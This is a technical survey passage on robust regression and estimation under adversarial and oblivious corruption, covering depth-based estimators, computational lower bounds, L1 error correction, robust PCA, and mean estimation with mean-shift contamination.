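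Robust methods usually trim extreme covariates, which is sensible when the covariates themselves may be corrupt. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2020) shows that Huber regression comes close to the optimal error in that setting if a filter first removes suspicious covariates. Whether to keep or discard extreme points therefore depends on whether the analyst can trust the covariates.

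### Several covariates

The estimator cannot be extended to d covariates by keeping the observations with the longest covariate vectors, because Gaussian vectors in high dimension nearly all have the same length. When d = 1,000, the typical length is 31.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7, so any threshold keeps almost everything, almost nothing, or a set whose vectors are barely longer than the rest.

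An observation's usefulness depends on how far x extends in the direction of the estimate's error. If the estimate is β* + r·v for a unit vector v, the error changes the observation's residual by r·|v·x|, which is large only when |v·x| is. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore modify regression depth, defined earlier, so that for each direction v it counts only observations with |v·x| ≥ t. The estimator is the candidate with the greatest modified depth. Every observation is still useful, since every long vector has a large projection in some directions.

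The proof compares three effects on the depth, each measured relative to the share of observations with |v·x| ≥ t:

- An error of r in direction v lowers the depth by a proportion of order rt/σ.
- Corruption changes it by a proportion of at most about ε, because the adversary corrupts the same share of observations at every x.
- Random sampling changes it by a proportion of order √(d/n)·e^(t²) at most.

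An estimation error of size r is possible only if corruption and sampling noise can mask its effect, so r is at most of order (σ/t)(ε + √(d/n)·e^(t²)). Setting t = ½√log(nε²/d + e) gives the optimal rate. This threshold depends on ε, but when ε is unknown, a standard procedure can choose t from the data without worsening the order of the error.

### How much the clean covariates are worth

With ε = 0.1, d = 10 and a million observations, nε²/d is 1,000 and the square root of its logarithm is about 2.6. Ignoring constants, the corruption term falls from 0.1σ to 0.038σ. Halving it to 0.019σ would take about 10¹⁵ observations.

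The gain is this slow because Gaussian tails are thin. To tell apart two slopes that differ by δ, the learner needs covariates larger in magnitude than roughly εσ/δ, and the frequency of covariates of size x falls like e^(−x²/2). Halving δ doubles the covariate size required, which raises the required nε²/d to about its fourth power.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that no estimator does better. Here the adversary has to confuse the learner about 2^d or more well-separated directions for β* at once, whereas the argument for Huber contamination compares only two candidates. The adversary can do this at most values of x, because it can make any number of Gaussians with standard deviation σ look alike if their means lie within √(2π)·σε/(1 − ε) of one another, which is 0.28σ for ε = 0.1. Only covariates with unusually large projections give the learner any information, and below the stated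 rate there are too few of them to identify the right direction.

This result contradicts a lower bound that Chinot (2019) claimed in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*. Chinot argued that the best possible error is the same whether the adversary corrupts whole observations or only responses, which would make consistency impossible at constant ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the mistake to the contaminated distribution in the proof, which changes the distribution of the covariates even though they are assumed to be clean. Chinot's upper bound is unaffected. Under this bound, for any convex loss with bounded slope and under a mild condition on the noise, the error is at most the clean-data error plus a term proportional to the share of outliers.

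The corruption term is smaller when the covariates have heavier tails. If the density of every projection v·x is proportional to exp(−|t|^γ/2), the term becomes σε/(log(nε²/d + e))^(1/γ). In the example above, it shrinks by a factor of 6.9 for Laplace tails (γ = 1), compared with 2.6 for Gaussian covariates (γ = 2). Under Huber contamination, the rate does not depend on γ.

Bounded covariates may give no gain. If x is always +1 or −1, the adversary can hide a slope difference of 0.28σ at every observation, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14σ. Similarly, *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) proves that no algorithm for arbitrary fixed covariates can guarantee a mean squared prediction error below order ε²σ².

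### The computational barrier

Nobody knows how to maximise the modified depth efficiently when d is large. Median regression on all the data can be solved efficiently by linear programming, and Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that its error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε).

They also give evidence that no polynomial-time method improves on the order σε. To reach an error k times smaller than σε, for k above some constant, an SQ algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or an answer so precise that simulating it takes about d^(ck²) observations, for some unspecified constant c > 0. Without a limit on computing time, about (d/ε²)·e^(k²) observations are enough, up to constants, including in the exponent, so the number grows only linearly in d. For oblivious noise, the known gaps between the numbers of observations needed with and without such a limit are at most quadratic.

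The informative observations are those with large |v·x|, but a learner who doesn't know v can't identify them. Moment matching makes v difficult to find in the hard instances, as it does in those for list-decodable regression. Conditional on any value of the response y, v·x has the same first m moments as a standard Gaussian, where m is of order k². There are about d^m products of m covariates, so searching for v by averaging such products takes a very large sample.

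The adversary must achieve this without changing the overall distribution of the covariates. At each y, it gives the outliers' v·x a Gaussian density plus a small fluctuation, and the fluctuations cancel when averaged over all y. Since a density cannot be negative, no fluctuation can exceed the Gaussian density. This limits the adversary to matching on the order of k² moments.

In the same construction, even polynomials of degree up to a small power of d need about d^(ck²) observations. This is evidence that algorithms much slower than polynomial time also fail with fewer observations. The clean responses in these instances all contain Gaussian noise, so there are no exact relations for lattice methods to use.

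The theorem does not rule out constant-factor improvements. It applies only when k exceeds some constant that the proof does not optimise, so a fast algorithm might still reach the gain of 2.6 in the example with ten covariates. With a single covariate there is no barrier, because there is only one direction to search and the truncated median regression is fast.

### When the adversary chooses which responses to corrupt

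Random placement of corruptions is a strong assumption. In a dataset of rents, it holds if every landlord is equally likely to misreport, but fails if owners of large flats misreport more often. A weaker assumption lets the probability of corruption depend on the covariates x, as a function ε_x that only has to average ε.

With one Gaussian covariate and ε = 0.1, the adversary can make slopes 0.37σ apart indistinguishable at every x, so no estimator can guarantee an error below about 0.19σ, however large n is. The adversary corrupts no responses at x = 0, about 13% at |x| = 1 and about 30% at |x| = 3. These proportions are close to those in the Huber construction, so concentrating the corruption at large |x| achieves almost as much as adding false covariates.

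Letting the adversary choose which responses to corrupt also reverses the ranking of the two estimators. Only 0.27% of Gaussian covariates lie beyond ±3, so an adversary with a 10% budget can corrupt every response that the truncated median regression uses. Median regression on all the data is safer, because the 10% of observations with the largest |x| carry 26% of the total weight, and corrupting all of them shifts the estimate by about 0.49σ.

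| ε = 0.1, one covariate, very large n | Randomly placed corruption | Positions chosen by covariate |
|---|---|---|
| Median regression on all observations | 0.11σ | 0.49σ |
| Median regression on \|x\| ≥ 3 | 0.042σ | Unbounded |
| Best possible | Tends to 0 | At least 0.19σ |

Dalalyan and Thompson (2019) prove in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ₁-penalized Huber's M-estimator* that Huber regression attains error of order σε, up to a logarithmic factor, even against an adversary who sees all of X and the noise before choosing which responses to corrupt and what values to give them. They treat the n possible corruptions as extra unknown coefficients, most of them zero, and penalize the absolute size of each. When a residual is small, the best value of its extra coefficient is zero and the loss stays quadratic. When it is large, the coefficient absorbs everything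 beyond a threshold and the loss grows linearly. Minimizing over the extra coefficients therefore gives exactly the Huber loss.

Earlier analyses bounded the errors in β and in the corruptions together, which gave a term of order σ√ε. Dalalyan and Thompson treat the corruptions as nuisance parameters and bound only the error in β, which reduces the term to σε. At ε = 0.01, the new term is ten times smaller, ignoring logarithms. The argument requires a design whose fitted values cannot closely approximate a vector with few nonzero entries, and Gaussian designs have this property with high probability. Dalalyan and Thompson concede that their constants are too large for practical use.

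Dalalyan and Thompson based the matching lower bound on a result for Huber contamination, which does not cover clean covariates. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved the bound for clean covariates with the construction that varies ε_x, so Chinot's conclusion holds against an adversary who chooses which responses to corrupt.

Simulations in this literature do not test that worst case. Dalalyan and Thompson used 1,000 observations of 100 covariates, added the same constant to every corrupted response, and found that the error grew linearly with ε up to ε = 25%. Chinot also saw linear growth, with outliers drawn from a wide uniform distribution under Gaussian, Student and Cauchy noise. The corrupted values in both experiments did not depend on the covariates, so the results show how the error grows at one sample size, but not whether some error remains as n increases.

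## Sparse and low-rank recovery with randomly placed errors

In signal processing, the uncorrupted observations are often exact, so a method either recovers the signal perfectly or fails. This makes it easier to separate the effects of the errors' locations and signs.

In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candès and Tao (2004) study a sender who encodes a message β* of d numbers as the n numbers Xβ*, with n > d. A faulty channel adds an unknown error vector e, so the receiver gets y = Xβ* + e and decodes it by median regression, which is a linear program. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace regression with oblivious errors back to this problem.

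### What median regression can correct

Candès and Tao prove that, for Gaussian X, this decoder returns β* exactly for every error vector in which at most a certain fraction of the entries are nonzero, so the adversary may look at X before choosing the positions and values of those entries.

The proof multiplies the received data y by a matrix F with FX = 0. This removes the message and leaves Fy = Fe, a system with fewer equations than unknowns, in which most entries of e are zero. Let δ_S be the smallest number such that ‖Fc‖² lies between (1 − δ_S)‖c‖² and (1 + δ_S)‖c‖² for every vector c with at most S nonzero entries. If δ_S + δ_2S + δ_3S < 1, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries of d, subject to Fd = Fy, recovers every e with at most S nonzero entries.

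This argument guarantees recovery only when a very small share of the observations is corrupted, 0.023% at n = 2d and 0.036% at n = 4d. In simulations, the decoder succeeded every time with up to about 17% corrupted at n = 2d and 34% at n = 4d. Part of the gap comes from the proof, whose constants Candès and Tao consider far too pessimistic. But the simulated errors also had random positions and signs, while the theorem covers the worst choice of both.

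Moving the estimate from β* to β* + u raises the absolute residual of each clean observation from 0 to |x_i·u| and lowers that of each corrupted observation by at most |x_i·u|. Median regression therefore returns β* if the corrupted observations account for less than half of Σ|x_i·u| for every nonzero u. If they account for more than half for some u, an adversary can make median regression fail by giving each corrupted observation a large error with the sign of x_i·u.

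For Gaussian covariates and n much larger than d, the 24% of observations with the largest |x_i·u| account for half of the sum of |x_i·u|. An adversary who chooses both positions and signs therefore needs to corrupt only 24% of the observations. If the positions are random, 24% of the observations account for about 24% of the sum, and the limit rises to 50%, where the two-line construction defeats every method.

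The limit disappears if the errors have random signs, because the effects of the corrupted observations then mostly cancel, as they do with the Huber loss. If the positions are also random, the clean observations outweigh the corrupted ones once n exceeds a constant times d/α², however small α is.

| Positions of the errors | Signs of the errors | Share that median regression corrects for n much larger than d |
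|---|---|---|
| Chosen after seeing X | Chosen after seeing X | 24% |
| Random | Chosen after seeing X | 50% |
| Chosen after seeing X | Random | Any share below 100% |
| Random | Random | Any share below 100% |

If the errors have random signs, an adversary who chooses their positions can still corrupt the most informative observations, which raises the sample size needed but not the limit.

When the design is Gaussian, errors independent of it can be treated as having random signs, by the earlier argument of flipping the sign of whole observations.

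### Nearly every pixel wrong

Face recognition made the problem harder because there could be more unknown coefficients than observations. *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) takes the response y to be a photograph of a face, with one observation per pixel. Each column of X is a training photograph, and the nonzero coefficients should belong to photographs of the same person. Wright and Ma minimise ‖β‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ subject to y = Xβ + e, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This is median regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

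Photographs of faces resemble each other closely. When Wright and Ma scaled their images of 8,064 pixels to length 1, the smallest inner product between any image and the normalised mean image was 0.723. They model the columns of X as tightly clustered Gaussian vectors, with common mean μ of length 1 and variance ν²/n in each entry. No entry of μ may exceed a constant times 1/√n, so the mean image's brightness cannot be concentrated in a few pixels.

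Their theorem allows any share of corrupted pixels below 100%, with errors of any size, if the positions and signs of the errors are uniformly random. The coefficients must be non-negative, and the number of nonzero ones must grow more slowly than n. If ν is also small enough, the probability of exact recovery tends to one as n and d grow in proportion. The limit on nonzero coefficients is unavoidable because determining k of them takes at least k clean pixels, and the theorem lets the share of clean pixels be arbitrarily small.

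Whether the method succeeds depends on the positions and signs of the nonzero entries of β* and e, but not on their sizes. Wright and Ma express the condition geometrically. Take the polytope whose corners are the columns of X and the positive and negative coordinate vectors. The corners that correspond to nonzero entries must span one of its faces. Equivalently, there must be a weight z_i for each pixel such that

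- z_i is the sign of the error at a corrupted pixel and lies strictly between −1 and 1 at a clean one;
- Σ_i z_i X_ij equals 1 for every photograph j that has a nonzero coefficient, and lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every other photograph.

The clean pixels must therefore offset whatever the corrupted pixels contribute to these sums. Suppose 90% of 8,064 pixels are corrupted and the entries of each column are all near 1/√n, or about 0.011. If the errors have random signs, the corrupted pixels typically contribute about 0.95 in absolute value to each sum, and the clean pixels can offset up to 9. If all the corrupted pixels are too bright, they contribute 81, and no choice of weights can offset that. The theorem is therefore possible because the signs are random. Random positions matter less, but they leave the clean pixels with a fair share of the image's brightness.

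To prove that suitable weights exist, Wright and Ma start from the least-squares solution of the equations and repeatedly pull back the entries that are too large. In a simulated case with 3,000 pixels, 1,200 photographs and 65% corruption, only 39 entries were too large at the start, and five rounds fixed them all.

In the simulations, the share of corrupted observations that could be corrected rose as n, the number of observations, grew from 100 to 1,600. When the number of nonzero coefficients was 5% of n instead, recovery broke down near 60% corruption at every size. With n = 500 and d = 125, the Candès–Tao decoder and a greedy algorithm both failed at around 40% corruption, whereas the new program still worked beyond 60%.

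On the Extended Yale B database, with 38 people under varying illumination, recognition was almost perfect with up to 60% of pixels randomly corrupted. Another experiment increased the image size from 34 × 30 to 96 × 84 pixels and the number of people from 4 to 38. The share of pixels the method could correct again rose with size. The test images in this experiment were artificial mixtures of seven training photographs of one person, so the coefficients could be checked exactly.

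Neither experiment tests a scarf or sunglasses with errors of random sign and position, because these objects cover a connected region and tend to be darker or brighter than the skin throughout. The theorem therefore does not cover these objects.

The corrupted share can also come arbitrarily close to one without the tight bundle. *Exact recoverability from dense corrupted observations via L1 minimization* (2011) studies matrices built from rows or columns of orthogonal matrices and adds small noise to every observation. In this setting, the number of nonzero coefficients has to fall as the number of errors rises.

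### Splitting a matrix into low-rank and sparse parts

Errors can also fall on the entries of a matrix that has no separate covariates. Suppose Y = L* + N is an n × n matrix, where L* has low rank r, meaning that r columns generate all the others, and N is zero except at the corrupted entries. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, recover both parts by solving

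minimise ‖L‖_nuc + λ‖N‖₁ subject to L + N = Y,

where ‖L‖_nuc, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of L, and λ is a fixed weight. Penalising the nuclear norm favours low rank in the same way that penalising absolute values favours zeros.

A matrix with a single nonzero entry is both rank one and sparse, so it could belong to either part. An incoherence condition excludes such cases. Let L* = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the low-rank part. The squared length of every row of U and of V must be at most μr/n, and no entry of UVᵀ may exceed √(μr)/n in absolute value. Here μ is the incoherence parameter, no longer the mean image. It is 1 for a matrix of ones and n² for a matrix with a single nonzero entry. The theorem allows ranks up to order n/(μ log² n) and a positive fraction of corrupted entries at random positions.

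Incoherence does not protect against chosen positions. In video surveillance, each column can hold one frame and each row one pixel, so that a still background has low rank and moving objects are the errors. Here are four pixels in four frames:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pixel 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

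The background may be 1 everywhere, with an object in front of pixel 1 in the last two frames, or it may be −1 at pixel 1, with an object there in the first two frames. Both explanations have rank one, two errors and μ = 1, so no method can determine which is correct. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, 500 errors in one row, among a million entries, create the same ambiguity. If 10% of the entries are corrupted at random, each row has about 100 errors, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so a row with 500 practically never occurs.

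The guarantee for randomly placed errors does not extend to an adversary, even one limited in how many entries it can corrupt in each row and column. Suppose the true matrix is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of zeros with ten 100 × 100 blocks of ones along the diagonal, which has rank 10. The adversary sets half of the last block to zero, 50 entries in each of its rows and columns. This corrupts 0.5% of all entries and at most 5% of any row. The result could equally be a rank-9 matrix with 50 ones added in each of those rows and columns. With r blocks, the adversary needs to corrupt only 1/(2r) of a row, which shrinks as the rank grows. The share of randomly placed errors that the theorem allows does not shrink as long as the rank stays within the theorem's limit.

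Random error positions are enough for recovery only while most entries are correct. If an adversary overwrites a random 60% of the entries with those of another low-rank matrix, the false matrix matches more of the data than the true one. d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers*, note that the analysis by Candès and colleagues accepts asymmetric errors when at least half of the entries are clean. With fewer clean entries, it requires independent errors that are symmetric about zero, but the clean share may then tend to zero. *Dense Error Correction for Low-Rank Matrices via Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) covers this dense-error case.

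These results assume that the clean entries are exact. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) allows small noise in every entry and proves an error bound proportional to the noise level. If the noise in each clean entry is at most ζ, the root-mean-square error per entry is at most of order nζ, so for standard Gaussian noise the bound is useless at any realistic matrix size.

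d'Orsi and colleagues replace the sum of absolute values with the Huber loss and keep the nuclear norm. They assume that the entries of N are independent and symmetric and that each lies within ±ζ with probability at least α. In place of incoherence, they require every entry of L* to be at most b in absolute value. The error per entry is then at most of order

(ζ + b)·√(r/n)/α.

With n = 10,000, r = 4, α = 0.2 and ζ = b = 1, this bound is about 0.2 and the earlier one is 10,000, ignoring constants. But when the clean entries are exact, the method of Candès and colleagues recovers L* perfectly, while this bound still contains b. Some dependence on b is inevitable without incoherence, because the adversary can hide a single entry of size b by corrupting it.

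The rate matches the one for regression. An n × n matrix of rank r has about 2rn unknown parameters and n² observed entries. Substituting these for the dimension d and the sample size n in the regression rate d/(α²n) gives r/(α²n) up to a constant, which is the square of √(r/n)/α. Consistent estimation likewise requires α to be well above √(r/n). If the learner knew which entries were clean, the problem would be ordinary matrix completion, and the error would be about √α times as large.

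### Sparse regression with an oblivious adversary

When only k of the d coefficients are nonzero, far fewer than d observations may be enough to estimate them. d'Orsi and colleagues minimise the Huber loss plus a multiple of ‖β‖₁. For a fixed design and independent, symmetric errors that lie within ±1 with probability at least α, the average squared gap between fitted and true values is at most of order k·log d/(α²n). With d = 10,000, k = 10 and α = 0.1, the theorem requires a constant times 9,200 observations, compared with a constant times a million without sparsity.

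Nearly sparse changes to the coefficients must noticeably alter the fitted values, and the design must be well-spread for such changes. As in the earlier theorem for fixed designs, the covariates need not be Gaussian and the error positions need not be uniformly random.

The symmetry of the errors determines how strong the penalty has to be. The penalty must exceed the largest coordinate of the gradient at β*, or the estimate will give nonzero coefficients to covariates that have no effect. When the error signs are random, each coordinate is a sum of n terms that mostly cancel, and the largest of the d coordinates is of order √(n log d). If the error signs matched those of one covariate, that covariate's coordinate would grow like n, and a penalty strong enough to suppress it would also suppress real coefficients, however many observations there were.

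### Two adversaries at once

*Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) combines oblivious noise with strong contamination. The oblivious adversary must leave at least 1% of the noise within ±σ. The adaptive adversary then replaces up to εn observations. The covariates have an unknown covariance matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by at most a constant factor.

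The oblivious adversary may corrupt 99% of the responses, but the fraction ε corrupted by the adaptive adversary must be below a small constant. In a more general version with inlier fraction α, ε may be at most a constant times α, because an adaptive adversary with ε ≥ α could find and replace every good observation.

The algorithm first truncates extreme covariate entries. As a result, some observations no longer follow the regression model, but the threshold is high enough that this affects at most about εn of them. The analysis counts these as additional outliers. A filter then removes or downweights observations whose covariates look suspicious. Finally, the algorithm minimises the penalised Huber loss on the remaining data.

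Independence from the design enters the proof in two places:

- **The gradient.** Before the adaptive corruption, the gradient depends only on the original covariates and the oblivious noise. Its terms cancel as before, and for Gaussian covariates each coordinate is at most of order √(log d/n). The adaptive adversary and the filter change only a share of order ε of the terms. These do not cancel, but there are few of them, and the filter keeps the false covariates from being too large.
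- **The curvature.** The set of observations with small noise is independent of the covariates, so their covariates are an ordinary random sample. The adaptive adversary can remove only a small part of this set.

Adaptive corruption therefore leaves an error that more data cannot remove, while the oblivious noise mostly affects the constants. If the covariates have bounded third moments and each entry has a bounded fourth moment, one version of the theorem gives an error of order σ√ε with about k²·log d/ε observations. A second version requires stronger conditions on the fourth and eighth moments, which Gaussian covariates satisfy. It reduces the error to order σε^(3/4) but needs about k⁴·log d/ε³ observations.

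At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1 and ε^(3/4) is about 0.03. With k = 10 and d = 10,000, the corresponding sample sizes are 92,000 and 92 billion, up to constants. For thin-tailed covariates, such as Gaussian ones, the second sample size drops to about k⁴ times a power of log d, plus k·log d/ε^(3/2).

Liu and Novikov also give SQ lower bounds, which suggest that the dependence on k is nearly optimal for fast algorithms. The bounds hold for Gaussian covariates and Gaussian noise, so the hardness comes from the adaptive adversary. Even when the covariance is the identity, SQ algorithms that correspond to fewer than about k² observations need more than polynomially many queries to reach a small constant error. When the covariance is unknown, SQ algorithms need about k⁴ observations to get well below √ε. With unlimited computation, about k/ε² observations would give an error of order ε for identity covariance,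 up to logarithmic factors.

An efficient algorithm can estimate the k-sparse mean of a Gaussian with error close to order ε, using k⁴/ε² observations up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Novikov leave open whether its techniques extend to sparse regression, because the simple ways of combining them with the Huber loss fail.

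## Mean estimation with a vanishing fraction of clean data

Without covariates, regression reduces to estimating a single number μ from observations y_i = μ + η_i. The earlier argument, which multiplied each observation by a random sign, fails here for the same reason it failed for the intercept, so we have to assume that the errors are symmetric. Suppose the η_i are independent and symmetric about zero, and each is exactly zero with probability α.

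### The 1/√n threshold

By the earlier coin-toss argument, the median equals μ whenever the number of observations above μ and the number below μ differ by less than the number equal to μ.

With n = 10,000 and α = 0.05, about 500 observations are exact, and the numbers of observations above and below μ typically differ by about 100. The median misses μ in fewer than one dataset in a million, however large the errors are. With α = 0.01, only about 100 observations are exact, the typical difference is still about 100, and the median misses μ about a third of the time. If the errors are ±1,000, each miss is off by 1,000. In general, about αn observations are exact and the difference is about √n, so α must be well above 1/√n for the median to be reliable.

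No other estimator can recover μ exactly with a much smaller α. Let the errors follow the discrete Gaussian distribution described earlier, with a standard deviation of T grid steps, so that an error is zero with probability about 0.4/T. If μ moves by one step, the data stay on the same grid and have almost the same distribution. Recovering μ exactly then requires locating the centre of a bell curve to within one step, but the best estimate is typically off by T/√n steps. For α = 0.002 and n = 10,000, T is 200 and the typical error is two steps. A step can have any length, so the error has no upper limit.

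Diakonikolas and colleagues note that regression with exact inliers is easier in principle than mean estimation, because about d/α observations determine the coefficients. Estimating a mean requires about 1/α² observations even with unlimited computing time. A change in μ moves all observations equally, whereas a change in a slope moves each response by a different amount, which takes the responses off the grid.

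### What symmetry does and does not provide

If the errors may be asymmetric and α is below one half, the data need not determine μ. Suppose 40% of the observations equal 3 and 60% equal 10. Either μ = 3 and 60% of the errors are +7, or μ = 10 and 40% of the errors are −7. In both cases α is at least 0.4. Requiring the errors to be symmetric about zero rules out both cases, and it determines μ because a symmetric distribution has only one centre. When α exceeds one half, μ is the value that most observations share, so symmetry is unnecessary.

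The median can fail even when the errors are symmetric. Suppose every error is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every observation is an inlier under the definition of d'Orsi and colleagues, since no error exceeds 1 in absolute value. But the median is μ + 1 or μ − 1, whichever is more common in the sample, and more data do not help.

A Huber loss that switches from quadratic to linear at 2 works well in this case. Near μ all residuals fall in the quadratic part, so the estimate is the ordinary average, which is off by about 0.01 for n = 10,000. The sum of absolute residuals is almost flat between μ − 1 and μ + 1, because moving the estimate within that range changes no residual's sign. The Huber loss is curved there because its derivative depends on the size of a small residual as well as its sign.

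D'Orsi and colleagues repair the median by first adding independent standard Gaussian noise to every observation. The noise fills the gap between μ − 1 and μ + 1, and the median of the noisy values differs from μ by about 0.02. In general, the error is of order 1/(α√n).

The repair makes the estimate less accurate when the inliers are exact. In the example with α = 0.05, the plain median returns μ exactly. If the other errors are very large, the median with added noise is off by about 0.25, and the Huber estimate with threshold 2 is off by about 0.4. A threshold close to zero would remove most of the Huber error here but would fail on the ±1 errors. The right choice depends on the scale of the ordinary noise, as it does in regression.

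Skewed ordinary noise can also bias the median, even when the corruption is symmetric. *First Order Stochastic Optimization with Oblivious Noise* (2024) illustrates this with errors that are usually ±5 and rarely zero. Suppose each observation also carries ordinary noise that is −0.1 in 99% of cases and +9.9 in 1%, which gives it mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1. This noise moves 1% of the observations near μ − 5 to near μ + 5. If only 0.5% of the errors are exactly zero, slightly more than half of the observations are then near μ + 5 or higher, and the median is 4.9 too high for any large n.

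The median can still serve as a rough first estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, ordinary noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ cannot move the median of a large sample by more than σ√(2/α), which is 20 here.

The Huber loss can also define the centre of a symmetric distribution that has no mean, such as the Cauchy distribution. In several dimensions, *Robust Mean Estimation Without Moments for Symmetric Distributions* (2023) defines the centre as the point that minimises the Huber loss summed over coordinates. The paper uses this loss instead of the quadratic loss, whose minimiser is the mean, to analyse data that an adversary has also corrupted.

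### Shifts chosen without sight of the noise

So far an error replaced the ordinary noise. In another model every observation keeps its noise, and the adversary can only move the value to which the noise is added:

x_i = μ + γ_i + σz_i.

The z_i are independent standard Gaussians, and at most εn of the shifts γ_i are nonzero. The adversary chooses the shifts before the noise is drawn. The shifts can have any sign and size, so the corruption need not be symmetric, but ε must be below one half. This model is known as mean-shift contamination or noise-oblivious contamination.

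An adversary who saw the noise z_i could choose γ_i to cancel it and place the observation at any value. It could then do everything that Huber contamination allows, which leaves an error of order σε. An adversary who does not see z_i can only produce outliers that are as blurred as the clean data. The outliers therefore cannot create sharp features in the data, which makes consistent estimation possible.

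The model comes partly from large-scale testing, where a researcher computes thousands of test statistics, for example one for each genetic variant. In theory, the statistic for a variant with no effect is a standard Gaussian. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) explains why this can fail when the statistics share a common random factor. If the factor accounts for a quarter of the variance and is two standard deviations high, the statistics for variants with no effect centre on 1 instead of 0. About 13% of them then exceed 1.96 in absolute value, instead of 5%. The researcher has to estimate the centre from the data, and the variants with real effects are the outliers. In many traits these may be a constant share of all variants, in which case an estimator with an error of order ε is not accurate enough.

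### Separating the shifts from the noise

The characteristic function of a random variable x is the average of e^(iωx), a complex number that depends on the frequency ω. For a sum of independent variables, it is the product of their characteristic functions. If the noise has characteristic function φ(ω), the data therefore have

φ(ω) · [(1 − ε)·e^(iωμ) + ε·q(ω)],

where q(ω) is the average of e^(iω(μ + γ_i)) over the outliers. The learner knows φ and can divide by it. What remains is an arrow of length 1 − ε that points at the angle ωμ, plus an unknown arrow of length at most ε. However large the shifts are, the unknown arrow never gets longer.

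With ε = 0.1, the unknown arrow can turn the sum by at most 0.11 radians. The angle therefore gives μ to within 0.11/ω, up to a multiple of 2π/ω. A rough estimate from a lower frequency identifies the multiple. The error is at most 0.11 at ω = 1 and at most 0.011 at ω = 10.

The same picture shows that ε < 1/2 is enough to determine μ. For any two different candidate values of μ, there is a frequency at which their main arrows point in opposite directions, so their tips are 2(1 − ε) apart. The unknown arrows can close a gap of at most 2ε, which is less than 2(1 − ε) when ε < 1/2.

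High frequencies require more data. An average of n terms e^(iωx_i) has a sampling error of at most about 1/√n, and dividing the average by φ(ω) multiplies this error by 1/φ(ω). For Gaussian noise with σ = 1, φ(ω) = e^(−ω²/2), so the error grows by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ at ω = 10. For Laplace noise with variance 1, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, φ(ω) = 1/(1 + ω²/2), so the factor is only 51.

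The table gives the sample sizes that this method needs with ε = 0.1, if the magnified sampling error may be as large as the adversary's arrow:

| Error in μ | Laplace noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,200 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 12,000 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.025 | 170,000 | 8 × 10³⁶ |

*Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (Kalavasis, Kothari et al., 2026) proves the general version of this contrast. For Laplace noise in d dimensions, its algorithm reaches error r with a number of observations and a running time polynomial in d and 1/r, provided ε is below some constant. For Gaussian noise, the algorithm needs 2^O(1/r²) observations even in one dimension. Kotekal and Gao prove a matching lower bound, so no method avoids this exponential growth.

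### Which noise reveals the mean

The amount of data needed depends on the shape of the noise. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion for general noise distributions, based on the noise's characteristic function φ. For two candidate means that are r apart, the clean data's contributions to the characteristic function nearly coincide at frequencies ω where ωr is close to a multiple of 2π. The adversary can choose the outliers to hide the remaining difference at these frequencies, but not at the others. Let δ be the largest value of |φ(ω)| over the frequencies that the adversary cannot hide, for the least favourable pair of candidates at least r apart. For a fixed ε, about d/δ² observations are enough, up to logarithms, and any method needs at least some fixed power of 1/δ.

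The bounds for several kinds of noise in one dimension, up to constants and logarithms, are:

| Noise | Enough observations | Necessary observations |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/r | (ε/r)^(1/6) |
| Laplace | ε²/r⁴ | (ε/r)^(1/2) |
| Sum of j uniforms | (O(ε/r))^(2j)/ε² | (ε/r)^((2j−1)/6) |
| Gaussian | e^O((ε/r)²) | e^Ω((ε/r)²) |

Except in the Gaussian case, the upper and lower bounds are far apart, so the criterion separates polynomial from exponential growth but does not give exact exponents. Smoother noise makes estimation harder because it lacks sharp features, such as the edges of a uniform distribution or the peak of a Laplace distribution, that blurred outliers cannot reproduce. Adding uniforms together smooths the edges away.

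Some noise distributions make consistent estimation impossible. For example, the density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))² has a characteristic function that is zero at every frequency beyond 2π. If two possible centres differ by less than an amount of order ε, the clean samples' contributions to the characteristic function are close at all other frequencies, and the adversary can make the two cases indistinguishable. Without corruption, data with this noise would still determine the centre.

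This analysis needs only one informative frequency. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues depends on the smallest value of |φ| over a range of frequencies, so it gives no guarantee for uniform noise, whose characteristic function is zero at some frequencies.

### The best rates for Gaussian noise

Kotekal and Gao determine, up to constants, the best possible error for Gaussian noise at every contamination level below one half. Let k = εn be the number of shifted observations.

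| Shifted observations | Best possible error |
|---|---|
| k ≤ √n | σ/√n |
| √n < k ≤ n/4 | σε/√log(eε²n) |
| n/4 < k ≤ n/2 − √n | σ/√log(e(n − 2k)²/n) |
| n/2 − √n < k < n/2 | σ√log(en/(n − 2k)²) |

Up to √n shifted observations add no more error than ordinary sampling noise. Beyond √n, the error is smaller than under Huber contamination by a factor of the square root of a logarithm. The second row has the same form as the error in regression with clean Gaussian covariates. The logarithm comes from the decay of the Gaussian characteristic function here, whereas in regression it came from the rarity of large covariates.

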